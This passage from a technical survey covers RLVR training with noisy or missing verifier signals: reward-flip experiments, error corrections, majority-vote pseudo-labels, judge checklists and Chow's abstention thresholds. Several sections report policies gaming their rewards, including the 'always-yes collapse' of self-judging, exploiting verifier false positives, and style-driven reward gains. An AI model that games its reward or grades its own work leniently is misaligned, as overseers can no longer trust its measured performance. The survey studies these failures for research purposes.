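The best evidence for letting a verifier guess comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* (Lv, Xie and colleagues, 2025). When Qwen-2.5-7B was trained on mathematics with 40% of the rewards flipped, its accuracy rose from 5% to 72%, compared with 75% when all the rewards were correct. A verifier that judged one response in five correctly and tossed a coin for the rest would have the same 40% error rate. If training generally tolerated this much error, discarding the cases a verifier cannot judge would often do more harm by losing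 training data than good by removing wrong rewards.

But this did not hold for every model in the study. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% of the rewards were flipped, even though J was 0.4, twice its value in the successful Qwen run. The theory predicts only slower learning at that value.

One likely reason is what the policy could already do before training. Lv and colleagues also rewarded Qwen-2.5-7B for using phrases typical of reasoning, without checking its answers, and its accuracy still peaked above 70%. Much of the improvement evidently did not depend on correct verdicts. In an experiment that Gupta and Joshi discuss, a related model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points from random rewards and 29.1 points from correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse.

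Researchers disagree about why random rewards produce gains. Some suspect that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, it completed 54.6% of the problems word for word, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. Others point to clipping, which may reinforce behavior the model already has, or to the model's general strength. Whichever explanation is right, good results on an old test set are weak evidence that a verifier's guesses are harmless.

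Model family alone does not predict how much a model loses either. In El Mansouri and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.2-3B lost almost nothing, while Qwen3-4B lost 27 points.

The harm also depends on whether errors affect whole prompts or single responses. Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for the whole group of responses to a question. Gupta and Joshi report that Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye tested both kinds of error on programming tasks. Flipping the rewards for up to 15% of groups left the best validation reward within 2 points of a clean run, but flipping them for just 10% of individual responses lowered it by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

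In GRPO, the effect of verifier errors depends on whether they occur together within a group. If all eight responses to a hard problem are wrong, flipping every reward gives eight 1s, and the advantages are still zero. If each verdict instead has a separate 10% chance of flipping, there is a 57% chance that at least one wrong response gets a reward. If only one does, its advantage is +2.65, so the policy takes a large step toward a wrong answer on a prompt that should have produced no update. Real verifiers probably fall between these cases. Gupta and Joshi cite a measurement by Xin in which a verifier's failures within a group of eight had a correlation of 0.53, though the difficulty of the shared prompt may explain part of it.

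None of these experiments tested errors that the policy could exploit. They also don't contradict Zhu and Kang's finding that wrong reference answers do damage, because those answers matched mistakes the policy was already making. *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?* makes the general point that a label can influence training only if the policy produces responses that match it.

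### Correcting for known error rates

A developer who knows how often the verifier errs can adjust for its random errors. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose two ways to do this in *Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Yet Noisy Rewards Under Imperfect Verifiers*.

The backward correction changes the reward so that its average equals the true one. It needs both error rates:

corrected reward = (reward − a) / (1 − a − b)

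If the verifier accepts 10% of incorrect responses (a = 0.1) and rejects 20% of correct ones (b = 0.2), the corrected reward is 1.29 for an accepted response and −0.14 for a rejected one. A correct response then averages 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14, which is 1, and an incorrect one averages 0. However, the correction also makes rewards vary more. If a is 0.4 and b is 0.5, the rewards become +6 and −4, and a few chance errors can dominate an update.

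The forward correction adjusts the policy update using only the false-negative rate, b. It gives each accepted response a weight of b and each rejected one a weight of −(1 − b). Correct responses then average (1 − b) × b − b × (1 − b), which is zero. Incorrect ones average −J, where J = 1 − a − b and a is the false-positive rate. The update therefore pushes the policy away from incorrect responses whenever J is positive, whatever the exact value of a. According to Gupta and Joshi, training software can estimate b as it runs by sending about 10% of a rule-based checker's rejections to a small verifier model.

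The forward correction raised the score from 20.4 to 31.2 when a checker wrongly rejected certain answer formats, the kind of error the correction was designed for. Gupta and Joshi put the gains from Cai and colleagues' methods with real verifiers at 1.2 to 2.8 points over a rule-based reward.

El Mansouri and colleagues use the same formula as the backward correction and estimate both error rates on a fifth of the training problems, where they have known right and wrong answers. Their largest gain with a real reward model was 6.7 points, for Llama-3.2-1B on grade-school mathematics.

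Applying the backward correction before ordinary GRPO normalizes the rewards has no effect, because subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation undoes any such rescaling. Cai and colleagues therefore apply their corrections after normalization, and El Mansouri and colleagues replace the standard deviation with an estimate of what it would be if the rewards were correct.

A comparison by El Mansouri and colleagues shows how uncertain such gains can be. Qwen3-0.6B reached 76.5% with no correction, 72.8% with only the reward formula, and 79.1% with both the formula and the new standard deviation. Because GRPO cancels the formula when it is used alone, the first two runs should have scored about the same. Their 3.7-point difference is probably due to chance or software details, and it is larger than the full method's 2.7-point gain.

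Both corrections assume that the chance of an error depends only on whether the response is correct. That is why the forward correction, which Zhu and Kang tested as PGFC, failed on their wrong reference answers.

Gupta and Joshi found no test of either method against false positives that the policy can exploit. In that setting, an estimate made before training would soon be out of date. Updating the estimate would help only until the policy learns to write responses that the verifier always accepts. Right and wrong answers then earn the same reward, and no formula based on the verdicts alone can separate them.

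## Can another signal stand in for a missing reference answer?

If a prompt has no usable reference answer, a developer can compute the reward from another signal. The cheapest signals are the policy's own responses and its confidence in them. The developer can also use a judge model, run the response as a program, or pay for correct answers to a small share of the prompts.

### The policy's majority vote

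*TTRL* (Zuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) replaces the missing reference answer with a pseudo-label, which is the model's own most common final answer to the question. The method sampled 64 responses to each question and gave a reward of 1 to each response that matched the pseudo-label. It assumes that an answer the policy reaches often is probably right, and it works only where software can extract and compare final answers.

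The team trained on test questions with the answers removed. Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, and Llama-3.1-8B from 4.6% to 10.0%. After training on AMC problems, a smaller Qwen model scored more than 20 points above its original majority-vote accuracy. This is possible because each training step uses a new majority vote over the current policy's answers, so the pseudo-labels can improve as the policy does.

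When Qwen2.5-Math-7B began training on AIME 2024, only 37% of the pseudo-labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. Suppose the correct answer is 12, and eight responses give 14, 14, 12 and five other wrong numbers, all different. The most common answer, 14, becomes the pseudo-label. The five other wrong answers don't match it, so they correctly get a reward of 0. Only the two 14s and the 12 get the wrong reward. When the pseudo-label is correct, all the rewards are correct, so the overall figure of 92% implies that about 13% of the responses to wrongly labeled prompts got the wrong reward. That is plausible, because the untrained model's answers were so scattered that the most common one made up only 16.6% of them.

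*TR-ICRL* (2026) reports a similar gap on AIME 2024, where 16.56% of majority votes but 71.71% of rewards were correct.

Reward accuracy overstates how useful the signal is. If a policy solves 13% of problems, a verifier that rejected everything would give the right reward 87% of the time and teach the policy nothing. When the vote picks a wrong answer, every reward of 1 goes to a wrong response and every correct response gets 0. The false-negative rate b is then 1, so J is −a, which is negative. On these prompts, the vote does the same harm as the wrong references that Zhu and Kang tested, which also matched the policy's own mistakes.

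According to *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a majority vote can fail because the policy's most likely answer is wrong or because a small sample happens to favor a different answer. Sampling more responses reduces the risk of an unlucky sample, but it makes a wrong vote more likely when the policy's most likely answer is wrong.

### Voting in longer runs

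He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on about 17,000 mathematics problems with majority-vote rewards. At first the policy did as well as one trained with reference answers, but then its accuracy on test problems fell while the voting reward kept rising. Gupta and Joshi report that reward accuracy in one of these runs fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within about 260 steps. He, Zuo and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature, batch size, KL penalty and group size, but even the most stable combination collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

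Their theory explains why. Let p be the probability that the policy gives the majority answer, and β the strength of the KL penalty. The best policy for a given vote has a new probability p′ that satisfies

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) × p / (1 − p)

A real update moves only part of the way there, but if the same answer keeps winning, p approaches 1. The formula does not depend on whether that answer is correct. Once all the responses agree, every advantage is zero, so the policy can no longer unlearn a mistake on that prompt.

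Larger groups sped up the collapse. It happened within 180 steps with 32 responses per prompt and within 220 steps with 16. Groups of eight or fewer stayed stable for a full pass through the data.

Over 600 steps, training remained stable on 32 or 128 problems but not on 512 or more. He et al. suggest that on the small datasets, the policy overfits to the few problems without changing its general behavior. This is consistent with the success of Zuo et al. on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems.

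In one test, He and colleagues chose 32 problems on which almost every majority vote was wrong, and the policy still improved on AIME 2024 and AMC. Correct pseudo-labels cannot explain that improvement. A better score after a short run is therefore weak evidence that the rewards identified correct answers, as with the gains from random rewards.

Average scores can also hide lost abilities. Gupta and Joshi cite a study of three models in which voting caused the policies to lose the ability to solve 21.6% of problems and learn to solve only 0.7% new ones, while pass@1 stayed flat or rose.

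In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong pseudo-labels cause the collapse. They trained three Qwen3 models on majority votes, and performance soon deteriorated. Training remained stable when they used the true answers to find and exclude prompts with wrong pseudo-labels. Abstaining on those prompts would therefore have prevented the collapse, if the verifier could have identified them.

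### The policy's confidence

A reward can also come from the probabilities that the policy assigns to its own words. This approach relies on the policy being more confident when it is right. He et al. compared four such rewards.

| Reward | How it is computed | What happened in training |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | Multiply the probabilities of all tokens in the response | Responses became too short |
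| Trajectory-level entropy | Average the log-probabilities of the chosen tokens | Responses became repetitive |
| Token-level entropy | Average how concentrated the policy's predictions are at each token | Responses became repetitive |
| Self-certainty | Average how far those predictions are from treating every token as equally likely | Accuracy declined slowly |

If the reward is the probability of the whole response, the policy can raise its reward by writing less. When every token has a probability of 0.9, a 10-token response has a probability of 0.35 and a 100-token response has a probability of 0.00003. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive, but the policy can then raise its score by repeating predictable text.

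To see whether such rewards correct mistakes, He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base separately on each of 25 problems, with a reward based on trajectory-level entropy. On 22 of them, training only increased the model's confidence in its initial answer, whether right or wrong. On the other three, two answers changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

Evidence on self-certainty is mixed. Gupta and Joshi describe one study in which it held up for 150 steps, and others in which longer runs collapsed.

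### Judges and checklists

A judge model can score a response without a reference answer if someone can state what a good response must do. *Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this on prompts with explicit instructions, such as a word limit or a required keyword. DeepSeek-R1 turned each prompt into a checklist of yes-or-no requirements. A judge model then checked each requirement, and the reward was the share it marked as met. The method assumes that the checklist covers what matters and that the judge notices failures. It also gives partial credit, so a response that meets two of three requirements earns 2/3 even though it fails the task.

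Because a program could check the real instructions, the team could measure how well each judge worked. They trained Command R7B and tested it on IFEval, a benchmark of similar instructions.

| Judge during training | Training steps | IFEval score |
|---|---|---|
| None (the starting policy) | 0 | 73.9% |
| Fixed copy of the starting policy | 200 | 73.8% |
| The policy itself, without safeguards | 400 | 55.1% |
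| The policy itself, with safeguards | 100 | 77.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 500 | 84.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 500 | 85.0% |
| Rule-based program | 500 | 88.9% |

When the policy judged itself without safeguards, it learned to answer "yes" to almost every checklist item. Dash and colleagues call this always-yes collapse and give two causes. First, because the same model writes and judges the responses, it tends to overrate the kinds it writes most easily. Second, each update changes both the writer and the judge, so the policy can raise its reward by judging more leniently, without writing better responses.

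The safeguards included training the judge on examples with known labels, taking up to eight votes on each item, and penalizing "yes" votes on responses that had failed the checklist. The judge also trained on recent responses, using its own votes as labels. An item counted as met if at least 75% of the votes were "yes" and as failed if at most 37.5% were. Items in between got no label, which is a form of abstention. Even with these safeguards, the policy gained only 3 points, while the outside judges produced gains of 10 to 11 points, though over more steps.

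The source of the checklist also affected the score. With GPT-OSS-20B as judge, the score after 200 steps was 75.1% with checklists written by the starting policy, 82.4% with checklists from DeepSeek-R1, and 85.9% with the real instructions. The judge also did better when it judged single requirements, with a J of 0.59, than when it gave one verdict on the whole response, with a J of 0.14.

A stronger judge does not make up for a poor checklist. Gupta and Joshi describe training a model on medical questions. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the response had not met grew from 39% to 65%. With a strong judge, there was no such trend. Yet other judges who compared responses without the checklist preferred the untrained model's on 78.4% of prompts. In a separate test outside training, a verifier without references rejected 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only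 17% of a strong model's.

Self-judging can work when the prompt contains a complete and simple test. He and colleagues had Qwen3 models solve Countdown, a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression with a given value, and judge their own answers. Reward accuracy dropped around step 200 as the policy exploited its own judging. It then recovered, and the policy kept solving more puzzles. The smaller base model succeeded with only one of the two judging instructions. A short program could check these answers perfectly, so the result is weak evidence about tasks that need a judge.

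### Votes filtered by a trained verifier

*CoVerRL* (Pan, Yan and colleagues, 2026) combines voting with self-judging. The policy votes on an answer, then acts as a verifier and examines a sample of the responses that gave the winning answer. If at least half of the policy's verdicts are negative, the software abstains on the whole prompt by dropping it.

Without correct answers to learn from, the verifier is trained to label responses with the most common answer "correct" and those with the rarest answer "incorrect". This can work because common answers are right more often than rare ones. Over many problems, the policy may learn to recognize poor reasoning, and then notice it even in a response that reaches a common answer.

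With plain voting, reward accuracy for Qwen3-1.7B-Base fell from about 95% to 80%. With the filter, it stayed above 90%, and pseudo-label accuracy rose from 75% to 88%. Some of that rise may come from dropping doubtful prompts, which improves the average even if no label changes.

Across three models, average accuracy was 4.7 to 5.9 points higher than with plain voting. That gain includes a second attempt when the model rejects its own first answer. On first attempts alone, the gain was 2.7 to 3.8 points. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy as a verifier on MATH-500 rose from 54.0% to 86.5%, but verifier accuracy did not always improve in other subjects. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy as a verifier fell from 56.9% to 55.2%.

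The verifier's main weakness is an error that gets the most votes on many problems, because training on those votes leads it to accept the mistake it is supposed to catch.

### Scores from running the response

Some tasks have no known best answer, but software can still measure how good a response is. For example, it can check that a route visits every city once and measure the route's length, even if nobody knows the shortest route. In *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained models on 12 programming-contest tasks of this kind. Their method, RiVER, runs all the programs in a group on the same hidden test cases and compares the results.

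If raw scores are used as rewards, a test case where scores vary by thousands dominates the average over one where they vary by tens. RiVER therefore ranks the programs separately on each test case.

The other problem comes from GRPO, which computes an advantage for each response separately. Suppose one program scores 100, five versions of an ordinary approach score 80, and two poor programs score 10. The mean is 65, so the best program is 35 points above it. The five ordinary programs are each 15 points above it, for a total of 75, so the update can favor the ordinary approach over the best one. RiVER gives the top program a much larger reward than the rest, but still gives other valid programs some credit.

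On ALE-Bench, a benchmark of similar tasks, training improved the rating rank of Qwen3-8B by 8.9% and that of GLM-Z1-9B by 9.4%. It also raised their average scores on two benchmarks of ordinary programming problems, which have definite right answers, by 2.4 and 3.5 points. Training on raw scores improved the ALE-Bench rating too, but the gains did not carry over to the ordinary problems.

RiVER needs a reliable validity check and a score that measures what the designer wants. Some mathematics problems can also be checked without a reference answer. He and colleagues cite work on integrals, where a program can test a proposed solution numerically at sample points. But if a question asks for a single number and the dataset has lost it, there is usually no such test to run.

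### "Verifier-free" methods still need a reference

Despite their name, verifier-free methods don't solve the problem of a missing reference. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcing General Reasoning without Verifiers*, introduced one called VeriFree. The policy writes its reasoning z for a question x, and the software then inserts the reference answer y* and measures how likely the policy was to give it:

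reward = π(y* | x, z)

If only one wording of the answer is correct, this reward equals the average reward from an exact-match checker. It varies less, because it doesn't depend on which answer the policy samples. Suppose that after some reasoning the policy would write "8/5" with probability 0.7 and "1.6" with probability 0.2. If the reference is "8/5", the reward is 0.7, although the policy would be right 90% of the time.

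VeriFree is useful when a reference exists but comparing answers is hard. On MMLU-Pro, a test covering many subjects, Qwen3-8B scored 67.2% after training with VeriFree and 65.9% after training with a model-based verifier. The two smaller models did about equally well with either method. The training data contained only answers shorter than seven tokens, so the comparison doesn't cover long answers.

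VeriFree has nothing to measure without a reference answer, and a wrong one may do direct harm. Part of each update raises the probability of the reference answer, in proportion to the probability the policy already assigns it. VeriFree would therefore reinforce a wrong reference most strongly when the policy already tends to make the same mistake.

### Buying labels for some prompts

A developer can also pay experts for the missing answers. Labeling every prompt may cost too much, so Wang and colleagues studied which ones to choose. They measure the value of a label by how much it would change the update. If A is the list of advantages computed from the true answer, and Ã the list computed from the majority vote, the corrective advantage gap is the distance between them:

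gap = ‖A − Ã‖

The table works this out for groups of eight responses in which three give the winning answer.

| Result of the vote | Correct responses | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| The winning answer is correct | 3 | 0 |
| The winning answer is wrong, and no response is correct | 0 | 2.83 |
| The winning answer is wrong, but two responses are correct | 2 | 4.81 |

A label is therefore most valuable when some of the policy's responses reach the right answer but more of them agree on a wrong one. When no response is correct, a label can still stop the policy from learning the wrong answer, but there is no correct response to reinforce.

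The gap cannot be calculated without the true answer, so Wang and colleagues train two small classifiers to predict it. Their method, CARE, applies the following rule at each step:

1. The first classifier estimates whether each vote is right. CARE keeps the most reliable pseudo-labels and multiplies their advantages by the estimated reliability.
2. For the other prompts, the second classifier predicts how many of the outvoted responses are correct, which gives an expected gap. CARE buys labels for the prompts with the largest expected gaps until it reaches the budget.
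3. It leaves the remaining prompts out of the update.

The classifiers learn from the labels already collected, using the spread of answers, the lengths of the responses and the policy's internal activations. With labels for 20% of prompts, CARE consistently beat majority voting on mathematics and logic problems and came much closer to the performance of training with all the labels. Wang and colleagues aim for the best checkpoint of each run, which a developer needs some labeled test problems to identify.

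Choosing the right prompts to label mattered more than having some correct labels. Labeling the prompts with the largest true gaps prevented training from collapsing, while labeling randomly chosen prompts did not. Finding the prompts with the largest gaps requires knowing every answer in advance, so the comparison shows what perfect targeting could achieve, which CARE can only approximate.

Yang and colleagues' DE-Venus software selects prompts before training. When a dataset has no answers, it ranks the prompts by the model's uncertainty and obtains labels for a small sample across the ranking. It uses those labels to decide which prompts to exclude, which to train on with pseudo-labels, and which to send for labeling. On public benchmarks, one configuration with 10% of the labels outperformed training with all of them.

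### Which substitutes add information?

Execution scores and purchased labels add information that the policy does not supply. An outside judge can too, but adding more judges may help less than expected because they often make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models together provided only about as much information as two independent judges.

Votes, confidence, self-judging and CoVerRL's filter all use only what the policy already contains. Experiments by Dash and colleagues show two separate consequences of this. When a fixed copy of the starting policy was the judge, the score did not improve, but it did not collapse either, because the judge could not become more lenient during training. When the policy judged itself, training could also change the judge, and the score fell by 19 points.

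These signals can still be useful, because a policy often gives a wrong answer to a question it can usually solve. Voting reinforces the policy's most frequent answer, which explains some of the gains in short runs on small datasets. In longer runs on large datasets, results eventually got worse in nearly every setting He and colleagues tried. Gupta and Joshi conclude that methods that stabilize such training without outside information can delay a collapse but cannot correct an error that most responses share.

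A little outside information can make a large difference. Besides the purchased labels, Gupta and Joshi cite two examples. JURY-RL uses a formal proof to check the answer with the most votes. In *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026), even an inaccurate verifier helped when it was used only to adjust the weight of each vote.

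## When should a verifier abstain rather than guess?

Some responses remain in doubt even after votes, judge models and purchased labels, so a developer has to decide how much doubt should make the verifier abstain. The standard rule comes from early work on machines that read printed text. Chow (1957), in *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, considered a machine reading characters blurred by poor printing or by noise in the device. The machine could name each character or decline to. Chow assigned a loss to each outcome and looked for the rule with the lowest average loss. Researchers in that field call declining "rejection", but it corresponds to a verifier abstaining, not to a verifier rejecting a response.

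### Chow's rule

Suppose that an error costs E, an abstention costs A, and a correct verdict costs nothing. A verdict that is right with probability p costs (1 − p) × E on average, so giving it is cheaper than abstaining only if

p > 1 − A/E

If the penalty is 5 for an error and 1 for an abstention, the verifier should give a verdict only when the probability that it is right is above 1 − 1/5, or 0.8. A verdict that is 90% likely to be right has an expected penalty of 0.5, so the verifier should give it. At 70%, the expected penalty is 1.5, so the verifier should abstain.

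A verifier can also be confident that a response is wrong. If q is the probability that the response is correct, then with the same costs the verifier should accept when q is above 0.8, reject when q is below 0.2, and abstain in between. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives these two thresholds and notes that the exact probability is unnecessary, since 0.88 and 0.96 both lead to acceptance.

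False positives and false negatives rarely do equal harm in RLVR, because the policy can learn to repeat a false positive. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) notes that unequal losses call for different thresholds, so accepting and rejecting require different levels of confidence. If q is the probability that the answer is correct, and a false positive, a false negative and an abstention have losses F, N and A, the verifier should accept when q > 1 − A/F, reject when q < A/N, and abstain otherwise.

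| False positive (F) | False negative (N) | Abstention (A) | Reject when q is below | Accept when q is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 5 | 3 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0.83 | 0.83 |

In the last two rows, the penalty for abstaining is so high that the verifier should always guess. If both kinds of error carry the same penalty, this happens once the penalty for abstaining is more than half the penalty for an error, because even a random guess is right half the time.

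The penalties are hard to set for GRPO because a wrongly accepted response does more damage when few others in its group pass, since it then gets a larger advantage. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states a version of Chow's rule in which the penalty for abstaining also varies from case to case. A developer could use it to penalize abstaining more on prompts with few other usable verdicts.

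### How likely is a verdict to be right?

Most checkers return a verdict without a probability. If the developer knows how often the verifier errs, Aksu (2026), in *Odds Law*, gives a formula for the missing number. Let p now be the share of responses that are correct, β the verifier's completeness, and α the share of incorrect responses it accepts. Then

probability that an accepted response is correct = pβ / (pβ + (1 − p)α)

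If a verifier accepts 81% of correct responses and 4% of incorrect ones, an accepted response is correct 95% of the time when the policy succeeds on half of its attempts. When the policy succeeds on one attempt in ten, an accepted response is correct only 69% of the time, which is below the 0.8 threshold. The verifier's acceptances are therefore reliable enough on ordinary prompts but too doubtful on prompts the policy solves less than about 16% of the time.

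Rejections, by contrast, are less reliable when the policy is usually correct. If the verifier rejects 9% of correct responses and 76% of incorrect ones, and 90% of the policy's responses are correct, then 52% of the rejected responses are correct. These calculations assume that the verifier's errors depend only on whether a response is correct, so they don't hold if the errors also depend on how the response is worded.

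A model-based verifier often returns a score that may not be a true probability. According to *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000), Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors, and separate thresholds for each class do better. A developer with labeled examples can choose thresholds without using probabilities. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) describes choosing the pair of thresholds on the ROC curve with the lowest total cost. The curve plots the share of correct responses accepted against the share of incorrect ones accepted at every possible threshold.

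### Looking safer by judging less

Raising the thresholds lowers coverage and should also lower the selected error rate, the share of the verifier's verdicts that are wrong. A risk-coverage curve plots this error rate against coverage. Suppose a verifier ranks 100 cases by confidence, and its verdicts include one error in the top 30, four in the top 60 and 12 in all 100. Its selected error rate rises from 3.3% at a coverage of 0.3 to 6.7% at 0.6 and 12% at full coverage. If the confidence scores were unrelated to correctness, the curve would be flat at about 12%.

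A different measure, the error rate over all cases, can fall even when the verifier is no better at choosing what to judge:

error rate over all cases = coverage × selected error rate

If 10% of a verifier's verdicts are wrong (its selected error rate), its overall error rate is 9% when it judges 90% of answers (a coverage of 0.9) and 3% when it judges 30%. The overall rate falls because the verifier abstains more often, which can make it look safer even though its verdicts are no more accurate.

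In *Audit-First VAPO*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) separated the two effects by training Qwen3.5-0.8B on grade-school mathematics with an unreliable verifier, using several rules for which verdicts to pass on to training. One rule dropped verdicts at random. Another kept verdicts with high trust scores, sent doubtful ones to a second verifier, and dropped the rest.

| Verdicts used in training | Coverage | Selected error rate | Error rate over all cases | Relative cost | Accuracy after training |
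|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100% | 9.1% | 9.1% | 1.00 | 70.5% |
| Random selection | 41.4% | 9.6% | 4.0% | 1.01 | 69.8% |
| Trust score above a threshold | 37.5% | 12.4% | 4.7% | 1.03 | 72.7% |
| Trust score above a certified threshold | 31.9% | 7.5% | 2.4% | 1.04 | 73.2% |
| Certified rule, doubtful cases to a second verifier | 41.3% | 7.0% | 2.9% | 1.16 | 74.1% |
| All cases to a second verifier | 73.7% | 6.7% | 4.9% | 1.38 | 73.5% |

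Keeping a random selection of verdicts cut the overall error rate by more than half, but the kept verdicts were no more accurate and the policy learned slightly less. When Hu and colleagues matched coverage and update size, the error rate among kept verdicts was still 2.6 points lower with their full method than with random selection (95% interval 1.6 to 3.6), so the full method was also choosing more accurate verdicts, in addition to keeping fewer.

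Puzzlingly, the policy did better when trained on the verdicts kept by the uncertified threshold than when trained on all verdicts, even though the kept verdicts were wrong more often than average. A low error rate among the kept verdicts is evidently not the only thing that matters for training. Each method had three training runs, so differences of less than a point are weak evidence.

### What a certificate can guarantee

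The certified rules in the table come with a statistical guarantee on the selected error rate. The developer first fixes a list of candidate rules, each with its own thresholds. Software runs every rule on a fresh set of cases and records its decisions before looking up the correct labels. For a target error rate ρ, it then computes two quantities for each rule:

excess = coverage × (selected error rate − ρ)

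margin = √(ln(3k/δ) / 2n)

k is the number of candidate rules, n is the number of cases, and δ is the accepted chance that the guarantee fails. A rule qualifies if its excess plus the margin is zero or less and it meets the limits on coverage and on calls to the second verifier. The software picks the qualifying rule with the highest guaranteed coverage. If no rule qualifies, the software abstains on every case.

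Because of the margin, certification can require many labeled cases. The best method in the table had a coverage of 0.4125 and a selected error rate of 0.0697 against a target of 0.08, so its excess was −0.0042. Certifying that result with a single candidate rule and δ = 0.05 would take about 113,000 labeled cases. Hu and colleagues list a calibration set of 512 problems for their additional experiments. At that size the margin is 0.063, and a rule with this coverage could not qualify even with no errors, because its excess would be only −0.033.

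In 57 of 60 repeated tests with correlated verifier errors, the selected error rate met the guarantee. But a certificate covers only the policy, verifier and kind of task that produced it. Under a certificate from the original problems, the selected error rate on another set of word problems was 10.7%, above the 8% target. Recalibrating on the new problems lowered it to 7.4%. The policy also changes during training, so the certificate needs renewing. Renewing it every time the policy generated new responses raised the relative cost to 1.47.

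The guarantee covers the share of wrong verdicts, not the accuracy of the trained model. It also requires trusted labels. If a developer can get those only for prompts with good reference answers, the guarantee is little evidence of how often the verifier errs on prompts whose references are missing.

A verifier cannot strengthen its guarantee by abstaining more often. In *Conformal Selective Acting*, Khosravi and Huo (2026) studied a related problem in which a deployed model must keep the error rate of its released answers below a limit. The uncertainty in their bound shrinks as the model releases more answers, but withholding answers does not reduce it. Their guarantee also assumes the verifier's verdicts are correct, so it does not cover any harm that the verifier misses.

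### Why a doubtful verdict may still be worth using

Chow's rule minimizes the loss from wrong verdicts, but a policy can learn from verdicts that are often wrong. In the example above, only 69% of accepted responses were correct when the policy solved one attempt in ten. This verifier's J is still 0.81 − 0.04 = 0.77, so the updates favor correct responses if the errors are random. Abstaining would discard these acceptances on hard prompts, where correct responses are rare.

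A developer can go further and pay the probability itself. If a response has a 60% chance of being correct, a reward of 1 is wrong 40% of the time and abstaining teaches the policy nothing. A reward of 0.6 is right on average. To see when this works in general, let c be 1 for a correct response and 0 for an incorrect one, and let s be the score paid in place of c. A basic policy update multiplies the reward by ∇log π, the direction of change that makes the response more likely. Paying s therefore shifts the average update by

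bias = average of (s − c) × ∇log π

The bias is zero if s equals the share of correct responses within every kind of response that the policy can learn to favor. Under that condition, a soft reward is also less noisy than a random 0 or 1 with the same average, and training can use every case because the verifier never needs to abstain.

This condition is much stricter than ordinary calibration, which requires, for example, that 70% of the responses scored 0.7 are correct. Suppose a judge gives both polite and terse responses 0.7, but 50% of the polite ones and 90% of the terse ones are correct. If the two styles are equally common, the judge is calibrated on average. But training on its scores won't favor terse responses over polite ones, and it will favor polite ones over a third style that scores 0.6 and is correct 60% of the time. As polite responses become more common, fewer than 70%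 of the responses scored 0.7 are correct, so the judge is no longer calibrated even on average.

GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation, and the division removes the uncertainty that a soft reward is meant to express. If four responses score 0.52 and four score 0.48, the standard deviation is 0.02 and the advantages are +1 and −1, the same as if the verifier had accepted four and rejected four with certainty. A developer who uses probabilities as rewards should therefore subtract only the mean.

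Real scores are often far from calibrated. Hu and colleagues had a model estimate the probability that its own answers were correct. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer, the right one got the higher score about 71% of the time. But the model's Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, was 0.370, worse than the 0.248 it would have got by always stating the base rate of 45%. The test covered only 22 answers, but it shows how a score can rank answers fairly well and still be a poor reward.

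Training can also teach the policy to raise the score without improving its answers. Gupta and Joshi describe experiments with process reward models, which score individual reasoning steps. When Agrawal and colleagues used such a score as the reward for whole responses, accuracy on grade-school problems fell from 71.1% to 31.2%. In another experiment, 43% of the reward a policy had gained disappeared when researchers rephrased its responses, which means that much of the gain came from style.

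Chow's rule depends only on which side of each threshold q lies, so the score can be less precise than a soft reward requires. If q rises from 0.4 to 0.6, a soft reward changes, but a verifier using Chow's rule still abstains. The policy may still learn to exploit the verifier by producing wrong answers that score above 0.8.

### Soft weights and hard filters

*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* gives the most striking evidence for using unreliable verdicts. The method starts from majority voting. A verifier model turns the calculations in each response into a short Python program, runs it, and checks whether the output matches the response's answer. In the main experiment, a response that passes gets five votes, any other response gets one, and the answer with the most votes becomes the pseudo-label.

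Only 25% to 39% of the responses that passed this check were correct. Even so, the weighted vote beat plain voting in all 15 combinations of model and test set, by 0.6 to 5.0 points. The largest gain was on AIME 2024, where Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B rose from 15.8% to 20.8%. Hard filtering, which ignores the votes of responses that fail the check, lowered accuracy in some cases.

Such a weak check can help because responses that pass it are correct more often than responses overall. If 8% of all responses are correct and 25% of those that pass are, passing raises the odds of being correct almost fourfold. The weighting also limits the damage when the verifier passes a wrong answer. Suppose six responses give the correct answer 12, three give 14 and one gives 9, and the verifier passes only the 9. Hard filtering makes 9 the pseudo-label, while the weighted vote keeps 12 by six votes to five.

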